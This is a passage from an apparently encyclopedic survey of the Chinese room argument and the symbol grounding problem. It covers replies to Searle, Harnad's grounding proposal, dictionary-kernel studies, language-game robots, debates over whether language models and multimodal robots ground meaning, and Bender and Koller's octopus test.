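Other critics accepted that the man, the room and the program understand nothing, and proposed a different machine. In their *robot reply*, the computer controls a robot with a television camera and limbs, so that it can see hamburgers and pick them up. They argued that this machine could attach meanings to its symbols, as a child does by seeing and handling things.

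Searle answered that the robot reply concedes that understanding is not just a matter of running the right program, since it also requires a causal connection to the world. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the arms, but he does not know this and is still following rules for symbols that mean nothing to him.

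Fodor agreed with Searle that running a program is not enough, but thought he was wrong about the robot. Fodor argued that Searle had shown only that a connection passing through a little man in the head is the wrong kind, not that every connection is. He admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was. At about the same time, other philosophers were coming to think that a word's reference depends partly on causal links to things outside the speaker's head. Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that a brain kept in a vat and fed a simulated world could not use the word "vat" to refer to vats. Searle rejected this approach and continued to tie meaning to the conscious mind.

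The robot reply fails as a defence of strong AI because it gives up the claim that the program alone is enough. Searle's answer does not refute it as a view about what machines could do, however. The man does not know where his symbols come from, which shows that they mean nothing to him, but on the virtual mind reply, something other than the man might understand them. Harnad later based his account of symbol grounding on a version of the robot reply.

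The *brain simulator reply* proposes a different program, one that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading the story. Anyone who denied that this machine understood Chinese would seem to have to deny that the speaker did too. Searle found this reply odd coming from AI researchers, who had hoped to explain the mind without studying the brain. He then imagined replacing the rulebook with water pipes that have a valve for each connection between neurons. The man follows English instructions to open and shut the valves, and Chinese answers come out of the pipes. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies only the pattern of firing and not the brain's power to produce understanding.

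Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, asked what would happen if surgeons replaced someone's brain cells a few at a time with chips that had the same inputs and outputs. On Searle's view, Pylyshyn wrote, the patient would keep talking as before but "eventually stop meaning anything by it". It is hard to say at which chip the meaning would disappear, or whether the patient would notice.

This case does not refute Searle. He could accept that meaning fades without any outward sign, or he could say that chips wired to living neurons have real effects on them and so may have some of the causal powers he always allowed an artificial brain might have. But if meaning can disappear while everything the patient says stays the same, then meaning makes no difference to what people say, which many philosophers find hard to believe.

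Searle also considered a robot that combined all these features and behaved just like a person. He agreed that it would be rational to believe the robot had a mind, but only until people learned that a program accounted for its behaviour. He did not object to the suggestion that engineers might one day build devices with whatever causal powers the brain has, but he said this was no longer the claim that thinking is running a program.

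### Other minds

People judge whether others understand Chinese by how they behave. According to the *other minds reply*, anyone who accepts this evidence from people should also accept it from computers. Searle replied that the question is what people attribute to others when they credit them with understanding, and that the room shows it cannot be merely computation with the right output.

The reply does not undermine the second premise of the narrow argument, because Searle does not need to observe his own behaviour to know that he cannot read Chinese. But it does make his overall position harder to defend. If visitors from another planet spoke fluent English, most people would credit them with understanding it long before anyone examined what was in their heads. Searle would need to explain why a computer with the same fluency should be treated differently. His explanation, that the computer's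 processing is known to be syntactic, relies on the broad argument.

The encyclopedia also raises a problem about evolution. Natural selection can favour a creature only for what it does. If a mechanism without understanding could produce exactly the same behaviour, understanding would give no advantage, and its evolution would be hard to explain. Searle could answer that brains happen to produce useful behaviour through understanding, even if some other mechanism could have produced it without understanding. Understanding would then help cause people's behaviour, but no behavioural test could detect whether a machine has it.

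### Intuition, light and speed

Many critics have said that the thought experiment only draws out an intuition, and that intuitions about minds are unreliable. Larry Hauser objected to Searle's step from the man seeming to understand no Chinese to his actually understanding none, since he might understand it without being aware of it. This objection directly challenges the second premise, but it is implausible because the man cannot use a single Chinese word, even to order lunch.

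Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, instead objected to the third premise of the broad argument. They thought the argument depended almost entirely on it and that it assumed what Searle needed to prove. To illustrate this, they imagined an opponent of James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The opponent argues that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces by themselves are neither the same as luminance nor sufficient for it. He then has a man wave a magnet in a dark room. According to Maxwell, the magnet produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so the opponent concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic.

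Maxwell was right, and the experiment is misleading because the man waves the magnet about 10¹⁵ times too slowly to produce visible light. Churchland and Churchland concluded that a room can look dark to someone who does not yet know what to look for. They thought that Searle's room did not understand Chinese, but that its appearance did not prove that symbol manipulation could never produce understanding.

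Searle replied that the two cases differ. Physicists can explain how electromagnetic waves cause what people see, whereas formal symbols have no physical powers to investigate. He also defended the third premise as a logical truth. In his example, the man gets bored and treats the characters as moves in a chess game, while a woman at the window reads them as stock market predictions. Nothing in the symbols makes the Chinese reading the correct one.

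The reply shows that a symbol's shape alone does not determine its meaning, but it is weaker when the symbols are part of a large system in use. Interpreting every exchange about hamburgers as a legal chess move would require its own enormous codebook, and the people outside would still be using the answers to talk about hamburgers. The luminous room therefore leaves the third premise unproved but does not refute it.

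The two rooms may also mislead because they are slow. Dennett argued in 1987 that a system too slow to cope with its surroundings is not intelligent, however complex it is. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagreed, and the encyclopedia gives a reason to side with him about understanding. Meeting aliens who thought a thousand times faster than humans would not show that humans had never understood their own languages. The room's slowness may explain why people find it hard to imagine that it understands, but it is no reason to think that a faster room would understand.

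### Running programs and bare syntax

Dennett, Margaret Boden and David Chalmers objected to the first premise of the broad argument, that programs are purely formal. The premise is easy to accept for a program printed in a book, but they argued that a computer running a program is a physical machine in which one event causes another. Dennett noted that a program on a shelf cannot even add. Boden argued that because a program makes a machine do things, it has "a toehold in semantics", based on what its instructions bring about.

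Chalmers made the point with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The conclusion is false, and the argument fails because only the written recipe is syntactic, not the baking.

Searle replied to such objections that if "program" means the abstract pattern, it has no causal powers. If it means a physical machine, the causal powers come from the hardware, which strong AI says does not matter. His own computers produced heat and a hum, and he saw no logical reason why a machine could not also produce consciousness, but he held that this would be a fact about the machine, not its program.

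Chalmers (1994) offered a third possibility in *On implementing a computation*. On his account, a physical system implements a computation if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. Every machine that runs a given program then has the same pattern of physical causes and effects, whether it is made of silicon or water pipes. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, which also answers Searle, argues that having a mind depends only on such a pattern.

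If running the right program is enough for a mind, minds differ from cakes, which also need flour. Searle often pointed out that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet and that simulated digestion doesn't digest a pizza. His critics can agree, but reply that an artificial heart that pumps blood does the work of a heart although it contains no muscle. The two sides disagree over whether understanding is more like rain or more like pumping, and the Chinese room does not settle this. Chalmers's parody shows that the broad argument has a gap where it moves from programs to running programs, but it does not show that running a program is ever enough for understanding.

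Searle later came to think he had conceded too much by calling computers syntactic. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, he pointed out that anyone who opens a computer finds no 0s and 1s, only voltages that someone has decided to count as 0 or 1. Engineers define a carburettor by its physical effects, so nobody can make one out of pigeons, but a computer can be made of nearly anything, including trained pigeons, because it needs only states to which someone can assign 0 and 1. He concluded that syntax is not a physical property like mass, but exists only relative to an observer. On the standard definition, he said, even the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the program's structure.

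Searle also argued that physics does not contain syntax, so even a wall could be described as running the word processor WordStar. He presented this as separate from the Chinese room, which was meant to show that syntax does not contain semantics. Block, Chalmers and others replied that a wall is not a computer. If a user of WordStar had pressed a different key, the computer would have gone into a different state, as the program specifies, but nothing similar is true of the wall. Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude walls, but he maintained that somebody would still have to assign the 0s and 1s.

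The critics are right that a wall does not run a program just because someone could describe it that way. They and Searle still disagree about whether a reliable pattern of causes counts as computation if nobody interprets it as such. If Searle is right that it does not, strong AI has no clear meaning, which is a different objection from saying that it is false.

### Language models in the room

In 2001 Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese room as science fiction, because a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker was far beyond the technology of the time. Searle, who died on 17 September 2025 (Kuhn, *John Searle (1932-2025)*, 2025), lived to see language models that converse in Chinese on almost any subject. Semafor's *‘Chinese room’ philosopher John Searle dies* (2025) described his argument as a case that AI could never be conscious, although he had left open whether some artificial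 system could think.

Suppose the man's rulebook is now a language model. He does the model's multiplications and additions by hand, writes down the next token and starts again. If the model needs a hundred billion multiplications per token and he does one every second, each token takes him over 3,000 years. Schank's group wrote SAM's rules by hand, but training produced the language model's rules, and its makers cannot simply read them to find out why it gave a particular answer.

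None of this affects the second premise of the narrow argument. Searle allowed any formal program, and the man would learn no more Chinese by multiplying numbers than by matching shapes. The virtual mind reply is also unaffected, since the man still only does the calculations.

People now know more about what a successful rulebook must contain. Searle's squiggles and squoggles suggest a list that pairs questions with answers. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that a Chinese speaker could ask the room for the sum of 7,823 and 4,567, or of any other two numbers. No finite list could answer infinitely many such questions, so the rulebook must include a method for adding. The rules must therefore capture some of the structure of what the questions are about. This does not show that the room understands Chinese, and Searle said that his adding machine understood nothing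 either.

Searle had already argued that the Chinese room argument also applies to neural networks. A single unit can do in sequence any calculation that many units do in parallel, so the man in the room could do it too. Searle also imagined a gym full of English speakers who each do the work of one or more units in a network, and claimed that neither they nor the gym would understand any Chinese. Churchland and Churchland replied that his argument applied to machines that follow rules for handling structured symbols, whereas networks transform one list of numbers into another. They added that a gym modelled on the human brain would need at least 10¹⁴ people, more than the populations of 10,000 Earths. They saw no reason to assume that such a gym could not think, if anyone could assemble it.

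Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, calls Searle's extension of his argument to neural networks a fallacy. Searle himself insisted that a simulation need not share the properties of what it simulates, so a man could simulate a network without understanding Chinese even if the network understood it. Copeland's objection works better for brains than for language models. A language model is itself a program, so a man who works through its arithmetic is running it, not just simulating it. Searle was right that his argument applies to such networks as much as to SAM, with the same strengths and weaknesses.

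Some writers still defend the Chinese room argument. Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025) uses it, together with Searle's account of intentionality, to distinguish AI computation from human thought. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach a conclusion close to Searle's with a different argument. They argue that words have literal meaning only if the right kinds of intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. They reject the suggestion that a model could defer to human speakers for its meanings, as people do when they use a technical term they only half understand, and the view that relations among a system's own concepts are enough to give its words meaning. They accept that readers can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's output.

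The argument depends mostly on the claim about intentions. A functionalist would say that a system has intentions, in the sense that matters, if it sets its own goals, plans, and corrects its own course. Someone who denies this needs a reason that does not already assume that programs cannot have mental states.

Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues the opposite, that language models fatally undermine Searle's argument. It says a model's embeddings form a map of what words mean, so the model has semantics as well as syntax. In a simplified map with two dimensions, lethality and speed, "rattlesnake" might be at (8, 3) and "tiger" at (10, 10). Searle's rulebook contained no such map. Models that also process images can connect words to things, for example by identifying an apple when someone points a phone camera at it and asks what it is. The essay sets consciousness aside and defines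 understanding as information processing that resembles, in the relevant ways, what happens in a person's brain when the person understands.

On that definition, there is a strong case that language models have some elements of understanding. This does not refute Searle, because the man in the room could do the arithmetic on the vectors without learning that any of them stood for a tiger. The camera does not help him either, since it turns the apple into more numbers, as the robot's camera turned the world into more squiggles. But the map makes the third premise less obvious, because the rules now contain a detailed record of how word meanings are related. Fodor and Searle disagreed in 1980 about whether a path from a real apple, through a camera, to the word "apple" makes the word about apples for the machine itself.

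## Connecting symbols to the world: Harnad's problem and the robots built to answer it

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist then at Princeton University, agreed with Searle that a program's symbols mean nothing to the program, but he treated this as a flaw that a better design might fix. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how symbols could have a meaning that is intrinsic to the system using them rather than "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Philosophers call parasitic meaning derived intentionality, and Harnad wanted to know what a machine would need to have original intentionality.

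### The dictionary and the zebra

Suppose someone tries to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more Chinese characters. Codebreakers have managed something similar with ancient languages, but they already speak a language and can guess what an ancient culture or an enemy government was likely to write about. Harnad thought that learning Chinese this way as a first language would be impossible, and that a purely symbolic program faces this harder task. He added in a footnote that the whole of Chinese literature, including computer programs, would help no more than the dictionary. The footnote would apply to today's language models when they learn from text alone.

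To Fodor's answer, that the right kind of connection to the world would give symbols meaning, Harnad objected that finding it is nearly the whole problem of explaining the mind. He also rejected the idea that engineers could finish a symbolic program first and attach a camera and an arm afterwards. His version of the robot reply starts with the senses and has three layers:

- *Iconic representations* are analogue copies of what an object projects onto the senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on a retina. By comparing two copies, a system can tell whether two things look alike, and how much.
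- *Categorical representations* are copies that a filter has reduced to the features that reliably separate members of a category from everything else. With these a system can identify a horse as a horse, and not as a mule or a donkey.
- *Symbolic representations* are strings of category names that describe which things belong to which categories.

The first two layers do not yet mean anything, in his view, any more than the image in a camera does. Even a system that reliably produces the word "horse" in front of horses has only a label. The label becomes a symbol when the system can combine it with others by rule, as in his example:

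1. A learner comes to recognise horses by experience and attaches the name "horse" to them.
2. The learner does the same with "stripes".
3. Someone tells the learner that "zebra" means "horse" and "stripes".

A learner who can identify horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a striped horse, could recognise a zebra on first seeing one. "Zebra" gets its connection to the world from "striped" and "horse", which already had one. The Chinese dictionary entry for zebra, "striped horse", is therefore enough for someone who knows those two words, but useless to someone trying to learn Chinese from the dictionary alone.

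Harnad proposed using a neural network to find the features that all horses share and donkeys lack. The network would receive sensory copies together with feedback about their names, and adjust itself until it named them correctly. Some philosophers and psychologists doubted that such shared features exist. Harnad replied that nobody had looked properly, and that learning algorithms were too new for anyone to say what they could find. Image-recognition networks have since learned to tell horses from donkeys, but this doesn't show that they use features common to every horse.

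Harnad proposed two checks for whether a system's symbols are grounded. The formal check is whether it is a system of combinable symbols, and the behavioural check is whether it can tell apart, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. A machine that matched people in all of this would pass his Total Turing Test, which he now calls T3 to distinguish it from T2, the ordinary Turing test that uses only words. He admitted that passing it would not guarantee that the machine has a subjective sense of meaning, but he thought nobody could hope to get closer to a guarantee. He also limited the problem to models of the mind, so an AI company that wants only good performance has no reason to care whether its program's symbols have intrinsic meaning.

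Harnad expected a lack of grounding to show in a program's performance. Symbolic programs of the time would describe a scene sensibly but then fail to infer that a telephone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room. Harnad took such mistakes as signs of ungrounded symbols, and he expected each correction to lead to another mistake. Language models make far fewer mistakes of this sort, so either they have some grounding or such mistakes are a poor test for it.

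### How few words need grounding

If "zebra" can get its meaning from "horse" and "stripes", most words might not need a connection of their own. Harnad and colleagues at the Université du Québec à Montréal tried to find out how many do. Their method treats a dictionary as a *directed graph*, a set of points joined by arrows, with an arrow from each word to every word it helps to define. The small dictionary below shares its first four definitions with a fifteen-word example from Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues (2008), in *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?*

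| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| not | not |
| good | not bad |
| bad | not good |
| eatable | good |
| rotten | not eatable |

A reader who knows none of these words can't learn any of them from the table. A reader who already knows "not" and "bad" can work out "good", then "eatable", then "rotten". Starting with "not" and "good" also works. The reader needs to know at least two words because the table defines "not" in terms of itself, and "good" and "bad" in terms of each other.

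Blondin Massé and colleagues proved that, in any dictionary, a set of known words is enough to learn all the rest exactly when it includes at least one word from every circle of definitions. If a circle contains no known word, the reader can't learn any of its words, because each is defined using another word in the circle. If every circle contains a known word, the unknown words form no circles among themselves, so there is always an unknown word whose definition uses only known ones. The reader can learn that word and repeat the process until no unknown words remain.

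The group then applied the method to four real dictionaries in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014). They first removed every word that no definition uses, then every word that this left unused, and so on until no more could be removed. In the toy dictionary, this removes "rotten" and then "eatable". They called the remaining words the kernel and searched it for the smallest grounding set.

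| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

The sets make up about 1.5% of each dictionary or a little less. The publishers of the first two, which are for learners of English, had meant to define everything with a fixed vocabulary of 2,000 words. The graphs showed that they had not kept to it, and that about 400 words would have been enough. No known method finds the smallest set quickly in every case, and the figures for the two largest dictionaries are only close to the minimum. Each dictionary also has a huge number of different sets of the minimum size.

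To get these numbers, the researchers simplified the problem by using only the first meaning of each word for each part of speech, ignoring word order and grammar, and leaving out function words such as "if". Seventeen years after the first study, Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025) were still working on the problem of multiple meanings in *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions*. They translate each definition into a formal notation that gives different senses of a word different labels, but they also use the first meaning when several definitions end up with the same label.

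The team had expected the grounding words to be concrete and learned early. The densely interlinked words at the centre of the kernel are indeed more frequent than other words and learned younger, but they are no more concrete than the dictionary as a whole. Concrete words are more common in the outer part of the kernel, and every smallest grounding set includes words from both parts. This makes the zebra example harder to extend. Abstract words often define one another, as "good" and "bad" do, and people have to learn at least one word in each such circle without a definition. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues suggest that people learn words like "misfortune" mostly through other words, but their theorem implies that this cannot be true of every abstract word in a circle.

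The graphs show how little grounding a vocabulary would need in principle, but not how any word gets grounded. Other researchers built robots to study that.

### Robots that make up their own words

Engineers had linked words to things long before Harnad's paper. In the early 1970s a robot called Shakey could obey a command to go into the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. Unlike SHRDLU, Shakey dealt with real objects. It used a camera to build a model of its surroundings, worked out what the command referred to, planned a route and drove there.

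The roboticist Rodney Brooks of MIT argued in 1990 and 1991 that robots could do without symbolic models of the world. His approach couples sensors directly to motors. A robot might slow its left wheel as its right-hand sensor picks up more reflected infrared light, and so veer away from an obstacle without storing any symbol for "obstacle". Brooks called his view the physical grounding hypothesis. A robot built this way has no symbols, so Harnad's problem doesn't arise for it. In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, a 2005 review of attempts to solve that problem, the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi concluded that Brooks had only postponed it, because a robot will need symbols to use even a simple language, and the question of what they mean to the robot will then return. That seems right, since Brooks showed that much useful behaviour needs no grounded words, but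 not how to ground them.

The Belgian AI researcher Luc Steels thought that Shakey already answered Searle's question as Searle had asked it. In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (2008), he wrote that a problem remained because Shakey's makers had decided what "pyramid" and "big" should refer to and had written the procedures themselves. He thought robots that learn from labelled examples had the same problem, because a person still chooses the examples and supplies the words. He wanted robots to invent both their categories and the names for them.

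His laboratories in Brussels and Paris spent about a decade on such experiments. In the early ones, called Talking Heads, software agents looked through steerable cameras at shapes on a board and played guessing games about them. Later experiments used robot dogs and then QRIO, a humanoid robot 0.6 metres tall and weighing 7.3 kilograms. The agents often took turns in the same few bodies, since the researchers could load one agent's memory into a robot for a game and then swap it for another's. In the colour game, two robots walk up to a table of coloured samples, and a round goes like this:

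1. One robot randomly becomes the speaker and picks a sample.
2. It looks for a category that fits this sample and none of the others on the table. A category is a region around a typical colour. If no category works, the robot creates a new one.
3. It produces its word for the category. If it has no word yet, it makes one from random syllables, such as "wabado".
4. The other robot finds the category that it has linked to that word, checks which sample fits, and points to it.
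5. If this is the sample the speaker picked, both robots strengthen their link between word and category and weaken competing links. If not, they weaken the link they used.

The robots start with no words and no colour categories, and no central program assigns them. Robots use a word more often after it succeeds, so successful words spread. In one experiment, 20 agents settled on a shared vocabulary and succeeded almost every time. When agents practised only telling colours apart, without naming them, they also succeeded, but their categories varied much more between agents. The categories also depended on the colour samples, so robots that saw only blues learned to distinguish fine shades of blue.

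Steels concluded that the symbol grounding problem was solved, meaning that researchers now knew how to build groups of robots that create their own grounded symbols. He restricted the claim to words that a robot can apply using perception. He did not expect "serendipity" or "holy water" ever to be grounded in perception, and he noted that a robot could hardly tell whether a bottle contains Bordeaux without reading the label. Harnad meant his scheme to ground words like these through definitions, which the colour robots did not have.

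In 2009 Angelo Cangelosi, a roboticist who had worked with Harnad, invited replies from colleagues in AMDNL, a newsletter on developmental robotics, under the title "The Symbol Grounding Problem Has Been Solved: Or Maybe Not?" In *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, he wrote that the most research was needed on the step from naming things to relating symbols to one another, as in going from "horse" to "zebra".

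### Whether the designer supplied the meaning

Taddeo and Floridi's 2005 review sets a stricter standard, the *zero semantical commitment condition*. Researchers may give a robot sensors, computing power and ways of learning, but they must not build in meanings beforehand or let anyone who already has meanings supply them from outside. Taddeo and Floridi examined eight proposals and found that none met this condition.

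Taddeo and Floridi first rejected Harnad's own proposal. If the network that picks out horses learns from labelled pictures, the meaning comes from whoever labelled them. If it learns without labels, a person still has to build in biases about what to look for and then check whether the resulting groups make sense. They made the same objection to a simulation by Cangelosi and Harnad that resembles the zebra lesson, because a trainer decided at every stage what counted as correct. In the simulation, a small neural network with 49 inputs for a picture and six for words learned to sort circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles, and then to name them. Later it learned from words alone that a square is symmetric and a rectangle is not, so the new words drew on the old ones' links to pictures. Taddeo and Floridi also rejected a robot population that evolves its abilities, because the programmer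 writes the formula that determines which robots survive.

They also rejected a version of the guessing game by Paul Vogt, who had developed the game with Steels. They argued that the game assumes robots whose symbols already have meaning and shows only how such robots come to share a vocabulary. They wrote that adding more people who have only the Chinese dictionary would not help any of them learn Chinese. The comparison does not suit Steels's colour robots, because each has a camera and forms categories from what it sees. They are more like a group of people without a dictionary who can all see the same table.

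The colour robots meet the condition for categories and words, since the designers supplied neither, but not for the game itself. The designers decided that pointing at a sample counts as picking it out, that a match counts as success, and that success should strengthen a link. Steels wrote that something is meaningful if it matters, for instance to survival or to keeping a job. A shade of blue matters to his robots only because a programmer attached a score to it. On a strict reading of the condition, then, some of the meaning still comes from people, and his claim to have solved the problem was too strong.

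A strict reading of Taddeo and Floridi's condition, however, would also disqualify children, who are born with evolved biases and learn words from adults who already speak. Nobody concludes that children's words mean nothing to them. The condition is a reasonable demand on anyone explaining how meaning could arise where there was none, but it is a poor test of whether a system that someone has taught now means anything by its words.

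Harnad asked mostly about the second of these. In his 1990 design, a teacher provides names, and the symbols are intrinsically meaningful because the system can pick out their referents by itself. Steels also credited Harnad with requiring the system to link symbols to their referents without human help, but that requirement is much more Taddeo and Floridi's than Harnad's. By Harnad's standard, the colour robots' main weakness is that they can do so little.

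Two years after their review, Taddeo and Floridi proposed their own solution in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*. They describe a robot made of two connected machines. The first moves around a laboratory, and each kind of action or input puts it into a particular internal state, such as one for turning left or one for a dark place. The second monitors these states and attaches symbols to them. The robot's first meanings are therefore its own states, and neither a trainer nor a goal has to supply them. But a designer still had to set up the second machine to name the first one's states. The meanings are also very thin, since someone could add a labelling device to a thermostat and get much the same result.

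### Multimodal models and current robots

Engineers have since built far more capable machines by a method that Steels had ruled out as a solution. A *vision-language-action model* takes in camera images and a written or spoken instruction, and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually start with a network already trained on text and captioned images, then train it on recordings of people steering robots through tasks. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, produced arm movements as tokens, just as a language model produces words. In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence demonstrated robots using its model π0.5 to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data.

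These robots fail Steels's test and Taddeo and Floridi's, because people supplied the words, the examples and the goals. They come closer to passing Harnad's than any earlier system. When asked to put the cup in the sink, such a robot can find a cup it has never seen and move it. It would be odd to conclude that the colour robots' "wabado" is more truly about a colour than this robot's "cup" is about cups. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to give up the idea that a system must invent its own meanings.

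Floridi has since argued, with the computer scientist Yiyang Jia and the mathematician Fernando Tohmé, that neither language models nor their multimodal and robotic successors solve the problem. Their paper, *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), says that these systems get around it by using text whose authors had already connected their words to the world. On this view, a person can learn that Paris is the capital of France, while a language model learns only that people write "Paris is the capital of France".

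They set this out with category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects and the arrows between them. A person with a question has one route to an answer through human writings, which the person interprets. A second route runs through a prompt, a trained model and its output, which again a person interprets. The model's answer is sound if every claim in it belongs to the set of claims that a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources:

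P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Here h is the situation of the person asking. If the question is what photosynthesis needs, the human set is light, carbon dioxide and water. A model that lists only light and carbon dioxide gives an incomplete but sound answer. Adding soil to that list would make the answer unsound, and Floridi and colleagues call the extra claim a hallucination. They also draw an arrow called experience that leads directly from the person to the world, which the model's route lacks.

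The mathematics clearly defines a sound answer, but it does not establish anything about grounding. Floridi and colleagues left the experience arrow out of the model's route because they already believed that models have no access to the world. Someone who disagreed could include the arrow.

Multimodal systems are the hard case for Floridi and colleagues, who discuss a 2025 experiment by Wu and colleagues. The experiment tested whether language models and vision-language models connect words with scenes. Given a matching scene or caption, the models assigned the right word a higher probability than word statistics alone would predict. The effect depended on particular attention heads, which are components that carry information from one part of the input to another, and disabling some of them made the models perform worse. Floridi and colleagues reply that the model has only linked one representation,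 the word, to another, the pixels. They add that multimodal models still differ from people in their grasp of what can be done with objects, citing a 2024 study by Jones, Bergen and Trott.

The second point is about how good current systems are, and better systems could remove it. The first is weak, because a human brain also receives signals from the eyes and never the snow itself. If working on signals rules out grounding, it rules it out for people too. Floridi and colleagues try to avoid this by classing camera data as content that humans have already grounded. That is plausible for captioned photographs from the internet, but no person composed the frames that a robot's camera takes as it reaches for a cup. Their remaining reason is that robots process data without experiencing anything. This may be true, but it turns a question about what words refer to into a question about consciousness.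 It also fits badly with Floridi's earlier work, in which the internal states of a small robot with light sensors counted as meanings.

Harnad replied in December 2025. He agreed that language models have no grounding, but called the experience arrow "a pale abstraction" of what grounding requires. He argues in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* that receiving input from things and naming them is not enough. A system must also be able to act on the things its words refer to, and must have learned by trial, error and correction to do the right thing with the right kind of thing. In his view, only a T3 robot would have this ability in full.

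He also disputed the word "circumvent". A person who learns "zebra" from a definition is building on words that experience has already grounded. A language model has no grounded words, so he argued that it cannot learn from definitions at all. He considered its performance on the Turing test cheating, because it draws on nearly everything people have written, a resource Turing did not foresee. Harnad estimated from the dictionary studies that a learner might need to ground as few as 1,000 words directly. It could then, in principle, learn the rest from teachers, books or a language model, even if the source had grounded nothing itself.

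Harnad's position is easier to test than Floridi's, because it concerns what a system can do. It also doesn't require people to see or handle everything they can talk about. People blind from birth can use colour words sensibly, and Harnad can say that descriptions ground those words for them. He did not expect ungrounded symbols to perform as well as language models do, and he explains their success as cheating. This explanation is less secure, because it assumes that a model's internal states have no connection to the world that could make them refer to things. Some philosophers dispute this assumption in a debate they call the *vector grounding problem*.

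Harnad's test is also in tension with his account of how a machine could pass it. T3 tests a robot's abilities, so the order in which the robot acquired them should not matter. Yet he insisted in 1990, and again in 2025, that grounding can only be built from the senses up. The builders of vision-language-action models work in the opposite direction, starting with words and captioned pictures and adding cameras and arms later. If one of their robots passed T3, Harnad would have to accept by his own test that its words were grounded. His claim about the route is therefore best read as a prediction that no robot built this way will pass, and so far none has.

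## Arguments over whether text alone can carry meaning

Harnad's view that language models cheat depends on the claim that nothing connects their internal states to the world. The clearest test case is a model trained only on text. Suppose someone asks such a model which river runs through Paris, and it correctly answers "The Seine runs through Paris." Readers will take "Paris" to refer to the city. The dispute is over whether the word refers to the city when the model uses it, or only when a person reads it. Most models in use today also learn from images, but philosophers and linguists still argue about the text-only case because it shows what text can supply by itself.

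### The octopus test

The best-known argument that text cannot supply meaning comes from two computational linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the initials stand for natural language understanding). They call everything observable about language its *form*, including marks on paper, bytes and the movements of a speaker's mouth. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and *communicative intents*, the things people use expressions to get across:

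M ⊆ E × I

The meaning relation M pairs expressions in a language (the set E) with communicative intents (the set I). A pair (e, i) belongs to M if a speaker can use the expression e to convey the intent i. A tourist who asks "Which river runs through Paris?" wants to learn the river's name, while a quizmaster who asks it wants to find out whether a contestant knows. Someone who asks "What's the river in Paris called?" may have the same intent as the tourist. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it, and intents concern things outside language, such as a city and a river.

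Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story. A and B, who both speak English, live alone on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is extremely good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

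O handles small talk well because it requires little more than coherent replies. A then sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks how B got on with it. O does not know what coconuts or ropes are, but "Cool idea, great job!" has often followed messages like this one, so O sends that. Bender and Koller argue that this reply satisfies A only because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks B how to make a weapon out of them. O cannot help, because a useful answer requires connecting the words to actual sticks and bears. A would then discover the deception, if she survived the bear.

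When Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, it produced fluent text that would not have helped her. Current models give usable advice, such as backing away slowly and making oneself look large. As a prediction about behaviour, then, the story has failed. One reason is that O had only two people's messages to learn from, whereas a language model's training text includes a great deal of advice about bears. But the argument itself does not depend on the bear:

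1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which concern things outside language.
2. Training text contains expressions but no intents.
3. A learner that sees only expressions has no way to work out which intents go with them.
4. So a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

The argument depends most on its third premise, which is less obvious than it looks. People can often learn about causes they never see from the effects they do see. Someone who writes "Paris" usually means to say something about Paris, so the text is evidence of that intent. Word order can be evidence too. "Veni, vidi, vici" lists Caesar's coming, seeing and conquering in the order in which they happened. A defender of the premise can answer that such evidence helps only a learner who already has some idea of what people might be talking about, as Harnad's codebreakers do. How much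 a learner could work out without that knowledge is partly a mathematical question, and researchers have proved theorems about it for simple artificial languages. Bender and Koller treat the question as already settled, but it is still open.

Their first premise has critics as well. In *Mapping Latent Spaces*, a scholar of historical texts points out that historians routinely find meaning in nursery rhymes, folktale motifs and ruins, which never had a single author with a clear purpose. This is a good reason not to equate all meaning with somebody's intent. But it gives little support to the idea that "Paris" has meaning for the model, because it is the historian who finds meaning in a ruin, and Bender and Koller already agree that readers can find meaning in a model's output.

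### Stochastic parrots

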